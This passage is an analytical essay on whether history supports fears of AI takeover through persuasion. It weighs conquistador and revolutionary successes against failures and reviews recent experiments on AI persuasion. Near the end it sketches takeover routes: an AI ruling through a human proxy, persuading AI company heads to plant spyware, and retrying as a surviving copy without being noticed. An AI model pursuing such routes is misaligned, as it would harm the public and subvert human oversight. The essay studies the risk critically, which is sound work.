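Kokotajlo expected people to accuse him of cherry-picking. He replied that three conquerors this successful from one small region and period, followed by dozens of lesser ones, could hardly be a coincidence. He also denied that the conquistadors had failed many times for each success. He argued that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas, and that there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed.

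After thinking of Cortés and Pizarro, he had also predicted that he would find similar stories from the same period, and a short search turned up Afonso, whom he had not heard of before. But he was looking for another success, and he could have found one even if most expeditions had failed. A stronger test would have been to predict the results of expeditions drawn at random from a complete list.

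When someone at the June talk asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation "or something". He added that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro too. If those two are the only successes, his guess implies a success rate of 14% to 25%. If another 24 lesser conquests also count, the rate is 68% to 81%. His claim that failures were few depends on what counts as success.

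Several failures of the period are well documented, and not all of them were cases of explorers getting lost:

| Expedition | What happened |
|---|---|
| Afonso at Aden, 1513 | His soldiers' scaling ladders broke, and he withdrew |
| Juan Ponce de León in Florida, 1521 | Local warriors fatally wounded him, and his colonists left |
| Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón on the Atlantic coast of North America, 1526 | About 150 of 600 colonists survived, and they abandoned the settlement within months |
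| Francisco de Montejo in Yucatán, 1527–1535 | He made two attempts and withdrew both times, and his son succeeded only in the 1540s |
| Pánfilo de Narváez in Florida, 1528 | Of about 300 men who marched inland, four reached Mexico |
| Hernando de Soto in south-eastern North America, 1539–1543 | He died on the way, and about half of his 600 or more men reached Mexico |

De Soto's failure is the most informative. He had been one of Pizarro's captains in Peru, so he had the experience that Kokotajlo thinks mattered. He also had steel weapons, horses and more men than Pizarro. In North America he repeatedly took chiefs hostage, much as Pizarro had seized the Inca emperor. One of these chiefs, Tascalusa, led him to the town of Mabila in 1540, where warriors were waiting to attack. The Spanish won the battle but suffered heavy losses, and the expedition never conquered anything.

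Kokotajlo could reply that de Soto found no empire to conquer. Under the possibility principle, this might be a good reason to leave him out. The population would then be the two attempts to conquer large American empires, and the Spanish won both. But two cases are weak evidence about the success rate. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, both would succeed a quarter of the time.

Leaving de Soto out also relies on hindsight. He and Narváez hoped to find another Mexico and could not have known there was none. A writer who excludes such failures from an argument about AI would have to show that the modern world resembles the Aztec and Inca empires in the ways that made them easy to seize, such as having a single ruler and many resentful subjects.

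Afonso's record is also mixed if we count by port, with three successes in five, not counting the times he lost a port and later regained it. He took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, but his attack on Aden failed, as did a Portuguese attack on Calicut in 1510 in which he took part. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso completed his plan by 1513, but he did not secure Hormuz until 1515 and never took Aden. Aden stood near the entrance to the Red Sea, so merchants could keep using that route, and Afonso did not close the ocean to other traders. His conquests were still remarkable for such a small force.

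Pizarro himself failed before he succeeded. His first expedition, in 1524, turned back. Ellis, in *Pizarro's 'Line in the Sand,' and our own lines to cross*, describes a speech that Pizarro made in 1527, during his second. Disheartened by the strength of the Inca, he had retreated to an island, and most of his men had gone back to Panama. When a ship came for the rest, he drew a line in the sand and urged them to cross it and stay, but only thirteen did. Ellis calls it "a speech that failed". Pizarro captured the emperor five years later. He had probably not become a much better speaker by then, but the Inca had been through a plague and a civil war.

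### Did diplomacy win the Aztec empire?

Kokotajlo's claim that the conquistadors won partly through diplomacy is causal. He called it a "non-expert guess" and reached it by elimination. He argued that technology cannot be the whole explanation, because 500 local warriors would probably not have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them. Individual genius cannot be the whole explanation either, because one small region was unlikely to produce so many exceptional commanders at once. That left strategic and diplomatic skill, which he thought the conquistadors had gained from earlier conquests.

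Critics in the comments argued that disease was the main cause. Smallpox and other diseases from Europe and Asia killed a large share of people in the Americas, who had no immunity. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption". He withdrew it after reading three history books, and in his 2021 review he wrote that the criticism seemed mostly wrong. One of his reasons was that Cortés had controlled the Aztec capital through the captive emperor for months before smallpox arrived. Another was that disease played no part in Afonso's success.

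Like Mill's Method of Agreement, the argument from Afonso works only if every conquest had the same cause. Smallpox might have been decisive in Mexico while better ships and cannon were decisive in the Indian Ocean.

Other commenters emphasised local politics. Many peoples in Mexico already resented the Aztecs and were looking for allies. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies at the final assault, so the Spanish were at most about 1% of the army. This fits Kokotajlo's view that conquest is largely a matter of winning allies, but it weakens the claim that a small force conquered an empire. If the city of Tlaxcala, Cortés's main ally, had its own reasons to fight the Aztecs, a less persuasive commander might also have won its support.

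The best evidence that Cortés's skill mattered comes from a comparison that Kokotajlo mentions for another reason. In 1520 the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force about twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, led by Narváez, who later failed in Florida. Cortés won over some of Narváez's men with gold and promises, attacked by surprise, and took most of the survivors into his own army. Both sides had the same weapons and the same immunity to smallpox, so technology and disease cannot explain this result. But the comparison shows only that Cortés could outwit a Spanish rival, and surprise probably mattered as much as persuasion.

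Even if skill mattered, applying this to AI is a further step. Kokotajlo believes the conquistadors' advantage came mainly from experience, and he accepts that an AI would presumably have no experience of taking over the world. He suggests greater intelligence might make up for this, but the conquests are not evidence that it would, since by his own account the conquistadors were not unusually talented.

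He adds that if they had no advantage in cunning or experience, his conclusion is "even stronger", because a small force would then need even less to win. That would be true if nothing else explained their success in place of cunning. If disease or local politics did, the lesson would be that small forces win in unusual circumstances, and an AI might never face similar ones.

### A catalogue of precedents

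*Precedents for the Unprecedented* (January 2026), by James Miller, covers far more history. It describes thirteen ways in which superintelligence could go wrong and pairs each with cases where a similar pattern "has already caused serious harm". Miller therefore chose his cases by their outcome. That suits his stated aim of showing that worries about AI follow patterns already seen elsewhere. One commenter planned to use the essay to answer people who ask how an AI could take over, which is a question about possibility.

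Several of the cases involve persuasion. The Bolsheviks took Petrograd in October 1917 with the help of newspapers, slogans and agitators, but they also seized telephone exchanges, bridges and railway stations. Miller credits the combination, so the case does not show what persuasion could have done alone. He also cites Nazi Germany, Stalin's Soviet Union and North Korea, where propaganda led millions of people to adopt goals they would once have rejected. These regimes already controlled the media and the schools, so their propaganda is better evidence of how persuasion helps rulers keep power than of how it helps outsiders gain it.

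Some of Miller's claims are about what usually happens, not just what is possible. He writes that revolutionary movements "almost always" discover that their most urgent task is to grab as much power as possible. His examples are the Jacobins, the Bolsheviks, Castro's movement, the Iranian revolutionaries of 1979 and the Chinese Communists, all of which took control of a state. Movements that failed may have behaved differently, or they may have behaved the same way and still lost.

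The catalogue contains some failed bids for power. In a section on hired soldiers who turned on their employers, Miller includes the Russian mercenary company Wagner, whose march on Moscow in 2023 ended within a day, and the mercenaries whose revolt Carthage put down in the third century BC. They qualify because they did serious harm. The section lacks hired forces that stayed loyal, such as the Swiss Guard, which has protected popes since 1506. Without them, a reader cannot tell how often hiring powerful outsiders ends badly.

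Miller accepted a version of this criticism. In a comment under *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, he agreed that the piece "would have been stronger if it included successful defenses".

### Which claims survive?

The table sorts the main claims by what they assert, and gives the support they get from successes alone:

| Claim | What it asserts | Support from successes alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders have risen to rule great powers | Possibility | Strong |
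| A force can take over without being stronger than everyone else combined | Possibility | Strong, though it may need many allies |
| An AI could rule through a human proxy | Possibility | Weak, because Lenin and Hitler did not stay under anyone's control |
| Backing many proxies, or waiting, would probably work | Likelihood | None without a base rate |
| The chance of an AI takeover is above 40% | Likelihood | None without a base rate |
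| Unusual ambition brought dictators to power | Cause | Weak, because the losers may have been just as ambitious |
| Diplomacy helped Cortés win | Cause | Moderate, mainly from his defeat of Narváez |

The claims about likelihood have the least support, and they matter most to anyone deciding how much to worry about AI persuasion. Some writers on AI risk start from the frequency of past events instead. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes, or sets of comparable past cases, to get starting estimates of the risk from superhuman AI. To his knowledge, nobody had tried this before, largely because such an AI has no real precedent. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* argues more generally that stories convey a risk well but are "a bad way to predict the future". Most stories are too specific to be probable, and their chains of causes are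 short and simple.

Using a reference class still requires judgement. Someone who compares AI with attempts to conquer large American empires will start from two successes in two attempts, while someone who includes every Spanish expedition will start from a much lower success rate. But other people can criticise the choice, because they can see which failures the estimate includes.

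## What does history say about AI persuasion when failures are included?

Nobody has counted the gifted persuaders who tried to take power and failed, so we can't yet estimate from history how likely an AI would be to succeed that way. Such a count is possible, though, and a few cases suggest what the result might be. Hitler and Lenin both failed before they succeeded, and their circumstances seem to have changed more than their skill did. In recent experiments, AI systems shifted people's opinions more than expert human persuaders did, but most of the effect wore off within months. This evidence is somewhat reassuring about an AI that would need a mass following, but much less so about one that would only have to win over a few powerful people.

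### Which bids belong in the comparison?

The outcome to explain is control of a state. A bid for control succeeds if its leader or party heads the national government for at least a year. Béla Kun, the Communist who ruled Hungary for 133 days in 1919, failed by that rule. A short enough minimum would make him a success, so researchers should set the minimum before they look at the cases.

Each case is a bid for power that began with few resources and relied on persuasion. A group could count as having few resources if it began with no troops, no share in government and no more than about 10,000 members. It relied on persuasion if its plan depended on winning over voters, members or soldiers, rather than on force its leaders already commanded. A bid ends when the group takes control, gives up, or loses so badly that it has to start again, so one person can make several bids. The population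 is every such bid in a given period, including those the police ended within weeks.

The definition excludes some famous people, successful or not, because they started with soldiers. Napoleon Bonaparte, one of the examples in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, was a victorious general with troops around him when he seized power in 1799. Wolfgang Kapp also had soldiers when he began his 1920 coup in Berlin, which collapsed within days.

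The two rules of Mahoney and Goertz then decide which failures are relevant. Suppose the theory has two conditions that favour success: a gifted persuader and a state in serious trouble. The table applies the rules to some well-known bids:

| Bid | Gifted persuader | State in trouble | Result | In the comparison? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, France, 1848 | No | Yes | Succeeded | Yes |
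| Lenin, Russia, 1917 | Unclear | Yes | Succeeded | Yes |
| Hitler, Germany, 1925–1933 | Yes | Yes | Succeeded | Yes |
| Hitler, Germany, 1919–1923 | Yes | Yes | Failed | Yes |
| Karl Liebknecht and Rosa Luxemburg, Germany, 1919 | Yes | Yes | Failed | Yes |
| Eugene Debs, United States, 1912 | Yes | No | Failed | Depends on the theory |
| Oswald Mosley, Britain, 1932–1940 | Yes | No | Failed | Depends on the theory |

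Every failure in the table has at least one of the conditions, so it qualifies under the rule of inclusion. A dull speaker in a stable country would have neither and would not qualify. It is less clear whether Debs, a socialist who won 6% of the presidential vote, and Mosley, whose fascist party never won a seat in Parliament, belong in the comparison. If, under the theory, nobody can take power this way while the state is sound, the rule of exclusion removes them both.

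But some writers think an AI could cause the crisis it needed, so removing Debs and Mosley would assume an answer to part of the question. It seems better to keep them and report the success rate with and without them. Researchers should also compare gifted and ordinary persuaders separately in sound states and troubled ones.

The seven bids in the table were chosen because they are famous, so three successes among them don't give a success rate for bids in general. A real study would need a list of bids compiled without regard to fame, and most of the names on it would be unfamiliar.

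### Judging skill without hindsight

People call leaders charismatic after they have won, so evidence of their skill has to come from before the outcome. There is plenty of such evidence for Hitler. *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) describes how he relaunched his party in February 1925 with a rabble-rousing speech in Munich. Within two weeks the Bavarian government had banned him from speaking in public, and Prussia, Saxony and many other states followed. These governments evidently thought he was dangerous eight years before he became chancellor.

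Even this evidence is ambiguous. Attendance at Nazi meetings fell during the ban and the party did badly in several state elections, which encouraged the view that Hitler would cause no more trouble if he were allowed to speak. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927. A researcher who relied on official opinion from that month might have concluded that he no longer had much influence.

Some leaders of failed movements seem just as gifted as those who succeeded. About 50,000 Berlin workers went on strike in June 1916 over the trial of Karl Liebknecht, who had spoken against the war at a May Day demonstration. The social reformer Beatrice Webb described Oswald Mosley in her diary in 1923 as an accomplished orator, nine years before he founded his fascist party.

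Louis-Napoléon is the reverse case. In October 1848 he spoke so badly in the French National Assembly that a deputy withdrew a proposal to bar him from the presidency, thinking it unnecessary. Two months later he won the presidency with about 74% of the vote. His uncle's name probably helped him more than anything he said.

Lenin is the hardest to code. A passage quoted in the school handout *LENIN* describes him as close to isolated among prominent Marxists by 1904, though he was starting to attract new supporters. The sociologist Max Weber called the Moscow uprising of December 1905 senseless and blamed it on "the Lenin group" and others. Lenin quoted this verdict with contempt in a lecture in January 1917, but it was a reasonable view at the time. Someone rating Lenin's persuasiveness on the evidence available that month might well have scored him low.

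### The same leader in different years

One way to separate skill from circumstances is to compare a leader's failures with his own later success, since his skill should be roughly the same in both.

In November 1923, during Germany's hyperinflation, Hitler tried to start a national revolution from a Munich beer hall. He failed because he needed Bavaria's leaders, army and police to join him, and they did not. In January 1933, during another crisis, the president appointed him chancellor and the army accepted it. The attitude of people who already held power had changed more than Hitler's ability to move a crowd.

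Hitler's election results followed a similar pattern. He could speak freely in Bavaria from March 1927, but his party won less than 3% of the national vote in 1928. It won more than 37% in July 1932, when the Depression had put about six million Germans out of work. But Selb and Munzert also count 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million, so his speeches might explain the rise.

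They tested this by comparing places that Hitler visited with similar places that he did not. If the Nazi vote rose by the same amount in both, his visits added nothing. Because he chose his venues deliberately, they matched places by how likely he was to visit them. They also left out neighbouring areas, whose residents might have travelled to hear him. The speeches had a negligible effect in the parliamentary elections. The exception was the presidential runoff of April 1932, after a very short campaign in which his opponent, the 84-year-old Paul von Hindenburg, made no public appearances. IFLScience's *Hitler's inflammatory campaign speeches weren't the deciding factor in Nazi Party rise* puts that effect at one to two percentage points in the areas where he held rallies.

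This method can miss large effects if they were the same in visited and unvisited places. If newspaper reports of the speeches had raised the Nazi vote by 10 points everywhere, the estimate would be zero. The method also doesn't measure what Hitler's persuasion did inside the party, where he recruited organisers and held rival factions together. Other kinds of campaigning may have worked better than speeches. Nazi marches through Hamburg, for example, seem to have raised the party's vote on average, though some areas turned against it.

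Lenin's circumstances changed even more. In the lecture published in French as *Rapport sur la Révolution de 1905* (1917), he recalled that before January 1905 his party had a few hundred organisers and a few thousand local members, and that moderate reformers mocked it as a "sect". During the revolution that followed, it gained a mass audience, with three Social Democratic newspapers in St Petersburg each selling 50,000 to 100,000 copies a day. By his account, no more than 8,000 armed rebels held out in Moscow for nine days that December, while the government kept the local garrison, which it did not trust, locked up. The government then brought in a loyal regiment and crushed the rebels.

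Lenin went abroad in 1907 and stayed for almost ten years. He was still abroad in early 1917 when the Petrograd garrison mutinied and the tsar fell. IADE's *Sobre la revolución de 1905* recounts that he returned in April by sealed train, with a party of 31 Bolsheviks, after negotiating with the German General Staff.

The July demonstrations offer a second comparison within 1917. Armed soldiers and workers, many of them under Bolshevik slogans, demonstrated in Petrograd against the new government. Troops restored order, the government ordered Lenin's arrest, and he went into hiding. Historians disagree about whether the Bolshevik leaders meant to take power in July, but less than four months later they ruled the city. Lenin can hardly have become much more persuasive in that time, but the government had few defenders by October, because General Lavr Kornilov had sent troops towards the capital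 and the government had let workers arm themselves to stop him.

These comparisons have serious limits. Leaders learn, so their skill is only roughly constant. After his 1923 coup failed, Hitler gave up on taking power by force and told an associate that the party would have to "hold our noses and enter the Reichstag", the national parliament. His trial had also made him known across Germany, so the failed coup contributed to his later success.

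Choosing leaders who eventually won also selects on the outcome, and it probably makes circumstances look more decisive than they were. The French revolutionary Auguste Blanqui took part in attempts to overthrow the government in 1839, 1848 and 1870. One regime fell in 1848 and another in 1870, but he never took power, and he spent more than 30 years in prison. A fair comparison of how the same leaders did in different circumstances would include people like Blanqui, who failed even when circumstances improved.

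A comparison that holds skill constant can't show how much skill adds. That requires comparing leaders of differing skill in the same circumstances. Alfred Hugenberg, who led Germany's main conservative nationalist party from 1928, was a dull speaker but owned newspapers and a film company that reached millions. His party's share of the vote fell from 14% in 1928 to 6% in July 1932, while Hitler's rose more than tenfold during the same Depression. The two parties differed in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of skill. But it suggests that the Depression alone does not explain Hitler's rise, and that owning media did not make up for whatever advantages the Nazis had.

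### How much could skill add?

The chance that a gifted persuader takes power depends on how often ordinary bids for power succeed and how much persuasive skill multiplies the odds. If 1% of ordinary bids succeed, the odds are 1 to 99. If skill multiplies those odds by ten, they become 10 to 99, a chance of 10/109, or about 9%.

| Success rate of ordinary bids | No gain | Odds × 3 | Odds × 10 | Odds × 100 |
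|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 2.9% | 9.2% | 50% |
| 10% | 10% | 25% | 53% | 92% |

People can therefore disagree about how much persuasive skill matters and still reach the same estimate. Someone who thinks 0.1% of ordinary bids succeed and skill multiplies the odds by 10 arrives at about 1%, as does someone who thinks 1% succeed and skill makes no difference.

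The base rate has to be the success rate for bids without the advantage. In version B of the invented bids, having an orator multiplied the odds of success by 81, and 1% of all bids succeeded. Multiplying the overall odds by 81 gives a 45% chance of success, but only 8.3% of bids with an orator succeeded. The calculation counts the orators' effect twice, because the overall rate already includes the successes they brought about.

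Success rates also depend on the stage at which counting starts. A tenfold gain in odds would raise the 26% success rate of the large violent campaigns Chenoweth and Stephan studied to 78%, but a newly formed group would start from a much lower rate.

As with versions A and B, nobody can estimate the multiplier from successes alone. We would learn more about it from a sample of perhaps 50 failed bids, with skill judged on evidence from before the outcome, than from another study of a success like Lenin's. Even then, we would not know how much of the difference in outcomes skill caused.

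### What have experiments on AI persuasion found?

Researchers ran several very large experiments in 2025 and 2026 that can show how much better AI is than people at persuasion, though no experiment can measure the multiplier for taking over a state.

In the largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, and rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and shifted opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would shift it by 15.9 points. In a follow-up with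 one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence added much more, whether or not the facts were accurate. About 19% of the models' claims were inaccurate overall, compared with about 30% in the most persuasive conditions.

Hause Lin and colleagues studied persuasion about candidates rather than issues, in an experiment published in *Nature* in December 2025. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI, summarises the main results. Before the 2024 election, more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the average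 effect of political advertisements tested in earlier elections. The effects were larger when the researchers repeated the experiment before elections in Canada and Poland. But according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, few people changed how they planned to vote, and the effects were weaker a month later.

Comparisons between AI and human persuasion are not always fair. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments with 19,145 people in which seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, the advertisements were 30-to-60-second videos, while the AI held an interactive conversation, so the format may explain part of the gap. Studies disagree on how much format matters. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and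 colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The much larger *Science* study found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

The hardest test so far gave the humans every advantage the researchers could think of. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched AI models against four kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. Some of the humans were international debating champions, who helped choose the issues, were paid to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's lead, in points on the same kind of scale, was:

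| Human persuaders | AI's lead |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

No individual human was reliably better than the AI. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, the AI also raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers did.

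These results give a rough sense of the multiplier's size. Among people who at first opposed the view they heard argued, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the different groups of humans. In terms of odds, the AI was between 1.8 and 2.9 times as effective, which is well short of tenfold. These figures measure individual opinions after one conversation, so they don't estimate how much AI would help a bid for power.

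An AI that worked through a human proxy might lose its lead over human debaters. The AI wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. A politician who spoke an AI's lines aloud would be under a similar limit. The proxy could still gain a lot, because an ordinary speaker would have material as good as a champion debater's.

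### From opinions to organised support

A shift of 10 points on a 100-point scale is an average change in agreement. It doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides, or that anyone would act on their new opinion.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured action directly by asking 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their names and email addresses. A conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Supplying facts about the issue was the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, although it was among the best ways to change their minds.

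The AI changed opinions mainly among people who disagreed with the petition, but it won signatures mainly from people who already agreed. Converting opponents and mobilising supporters therefore seem to be different tasks. A movement that wants to take power has to do both, and the people it converts may be the least likely to act on its behalf.

The effects also fade. The team that tested AI against debaters and canvassers contacted its participants again in September 2026, and the table combines the results with those of the petition experiments:

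| What the researchers measured | Effect of the AI conversation |
|---|---|
| Opinion immediately afterwards | 12.9 points |
| The same people's opinion 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 points |
| Signing a petition | 12.8 to 19.7 percentage points |
| Giving part of a £1 bonus to charity | 21p more |
| A new donation decision about 4.5 months later | No detectable effect |

The humans' effect on opinion fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, so the AI still led, but by only 1.5 points. Repeated conversations might preserve more of the effect. Participants had also agreed to take a paid survey, which makes their attention easier to get than a voter's.

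No one in these experiments was asked to work for a party for years, hide a fugitive or disobey an order to shoot. A bid for power depends on people doing such things together, and each of them has to trust that the others will too. Some supporters also matter far more than others. One regiment that refuses to leave its barracks can bring down a government, even though a few thousand new sympathisers may make no difference to it.

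*Synthetic political actors* (Malý, Sandri and Barberà, 2026) examines ten candidates and parties in democracies that presented an AI as a politician. Five reached a ballot. AI Steve came last of eight in a British parliamentary contest with 179 votes, and VIC, which ran for mayor in an American city, won 327. The exception is AI Anno, a digital version of the Japanese engineer Takahiro Anno, which came fifth of 56 in the 2024 election for governor of Tokyo. Anno's party, Team Mirai, won 11 seats in Japan's lower house in 2026.

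Team Mirai stands out among the ten for having a human leader and the most developed organisation, with 2,584 members and about 33,000 sympathisers. Someone who studied only Team Mirai might conclude that an AI candidate is a route to power. Most of the others had a website, a small team and some social media accounts. These projects were small, and several were closer to art than to politics, so we can learn little from them about what a determined and highly capable AI could do. The researchers also left out projects that had dissolved, which probably makes the group look more successful than it was.

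### Why the failures might be reassuring

The best argument for reassurance is that failed bids for power seldom lacked persuasive skill. Liebknecht could bring tens of thousands of workers out on strike, but soldiers loyal to the government still crushed the Berlin uprising and murdered him and Luxemburg. More eloquence would probably not have saved them. If the usual obstacle is that the army and other powerful groups support the government, an AI that adds only eloquence would face it too.

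An AI would also lack things that even the weakest human leader has. It can't hold office, so VIC's creator had to stand for mayor as its legal proxy. It has no body, so it can't lead a march in person or be jailed as a martyr. People may also be less willing to trust it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them, and found that they penalised the campaign both for using AI and for trying to persuade them. This disapproval may not protect people from being persuaded, however, because labelling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive.

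Defenders will have AI too. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes how Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", decided to use AI agents to text voters anyway. If rivals and governments all do the same, much of the advantage may cancel out. For example, if AI multiplied a bid's chance of success by 10 and the defenders' AI divided it by 5, a 1% chance would become 2%. This assumes that the defenders' AI works for them, because the gains would not cancel if one system were advising both sides.

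### Why human history might mislead

All the persuaders in the historical record were human, so even a perfect count of the failures would measure the effect of skill only within the human range. A multiplier estimated from orators may be a poor guide to the effect of a system that is as far beyond them as they were beyond everyone else. The experiments do not rule this out, because they tested short text conversations with models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and developers have since released stronger ones.

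An AI could also reach far more people than any orator. *Artificial Influence* (2023) argued early on that someone who can persuade millions of people directly doesn't have to wait for the message to pass from person to person. Hitler needed six years to reach a total attendance of 4.5 million. CBS News reports that AI agents can hold thousands of conversations in a day. At 5,000 a day, 4.5 million conversations would take about two and a half years, and at a million a day, less than a week.

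The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the number of people who see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is, because its total effect depends on both. Getting people's attention is still difficult, but many now seek out the AI themselves. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports that millions of Americans turn to chatbots for information about elections. A chatbot that people consult every week could also renew effects that would otherwise fade.

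Failure also need not end an AI's efforts. During Hitler's failed putsch in 1923, police shot dead the man marching arm in arm with him, and a slightly different aim would have killed Hitler. An AI that survived as a copy could try again with everything it had learned. Defenders would also learn from the attempt, so this advantage is greatest if nobody notices that the AI was behind it.

The strongest reason for doubt is that an AI might not need a mass movement. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that the first targets would be the heads of AI companies, who tend to expect good things from AI and are fond of what they have built. A company under an AI's influence could put spyware into software used almost everywhere. The obstacles that stopped Liebknecht and Mosley would not apply, because the people the AI persuaded would already hold power.

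For this scenario, a better comparison than failed revolutions would be the advisers and favourites who gained influence over a ruler, such as Grigori Rasputin at the Russian court. Their success rate may be much higher than that of revolutionaries, since they have to convince only one person. Rasputin's influence also had a limit, because other members of the elite resented it and murdered him in 1916. But he is famous because he succeeded for a time, so to estimate the risk, researchers would also have to count the advisers whom rulers ignored or dismissed. Those are even harder to find than failed revolutionaries.
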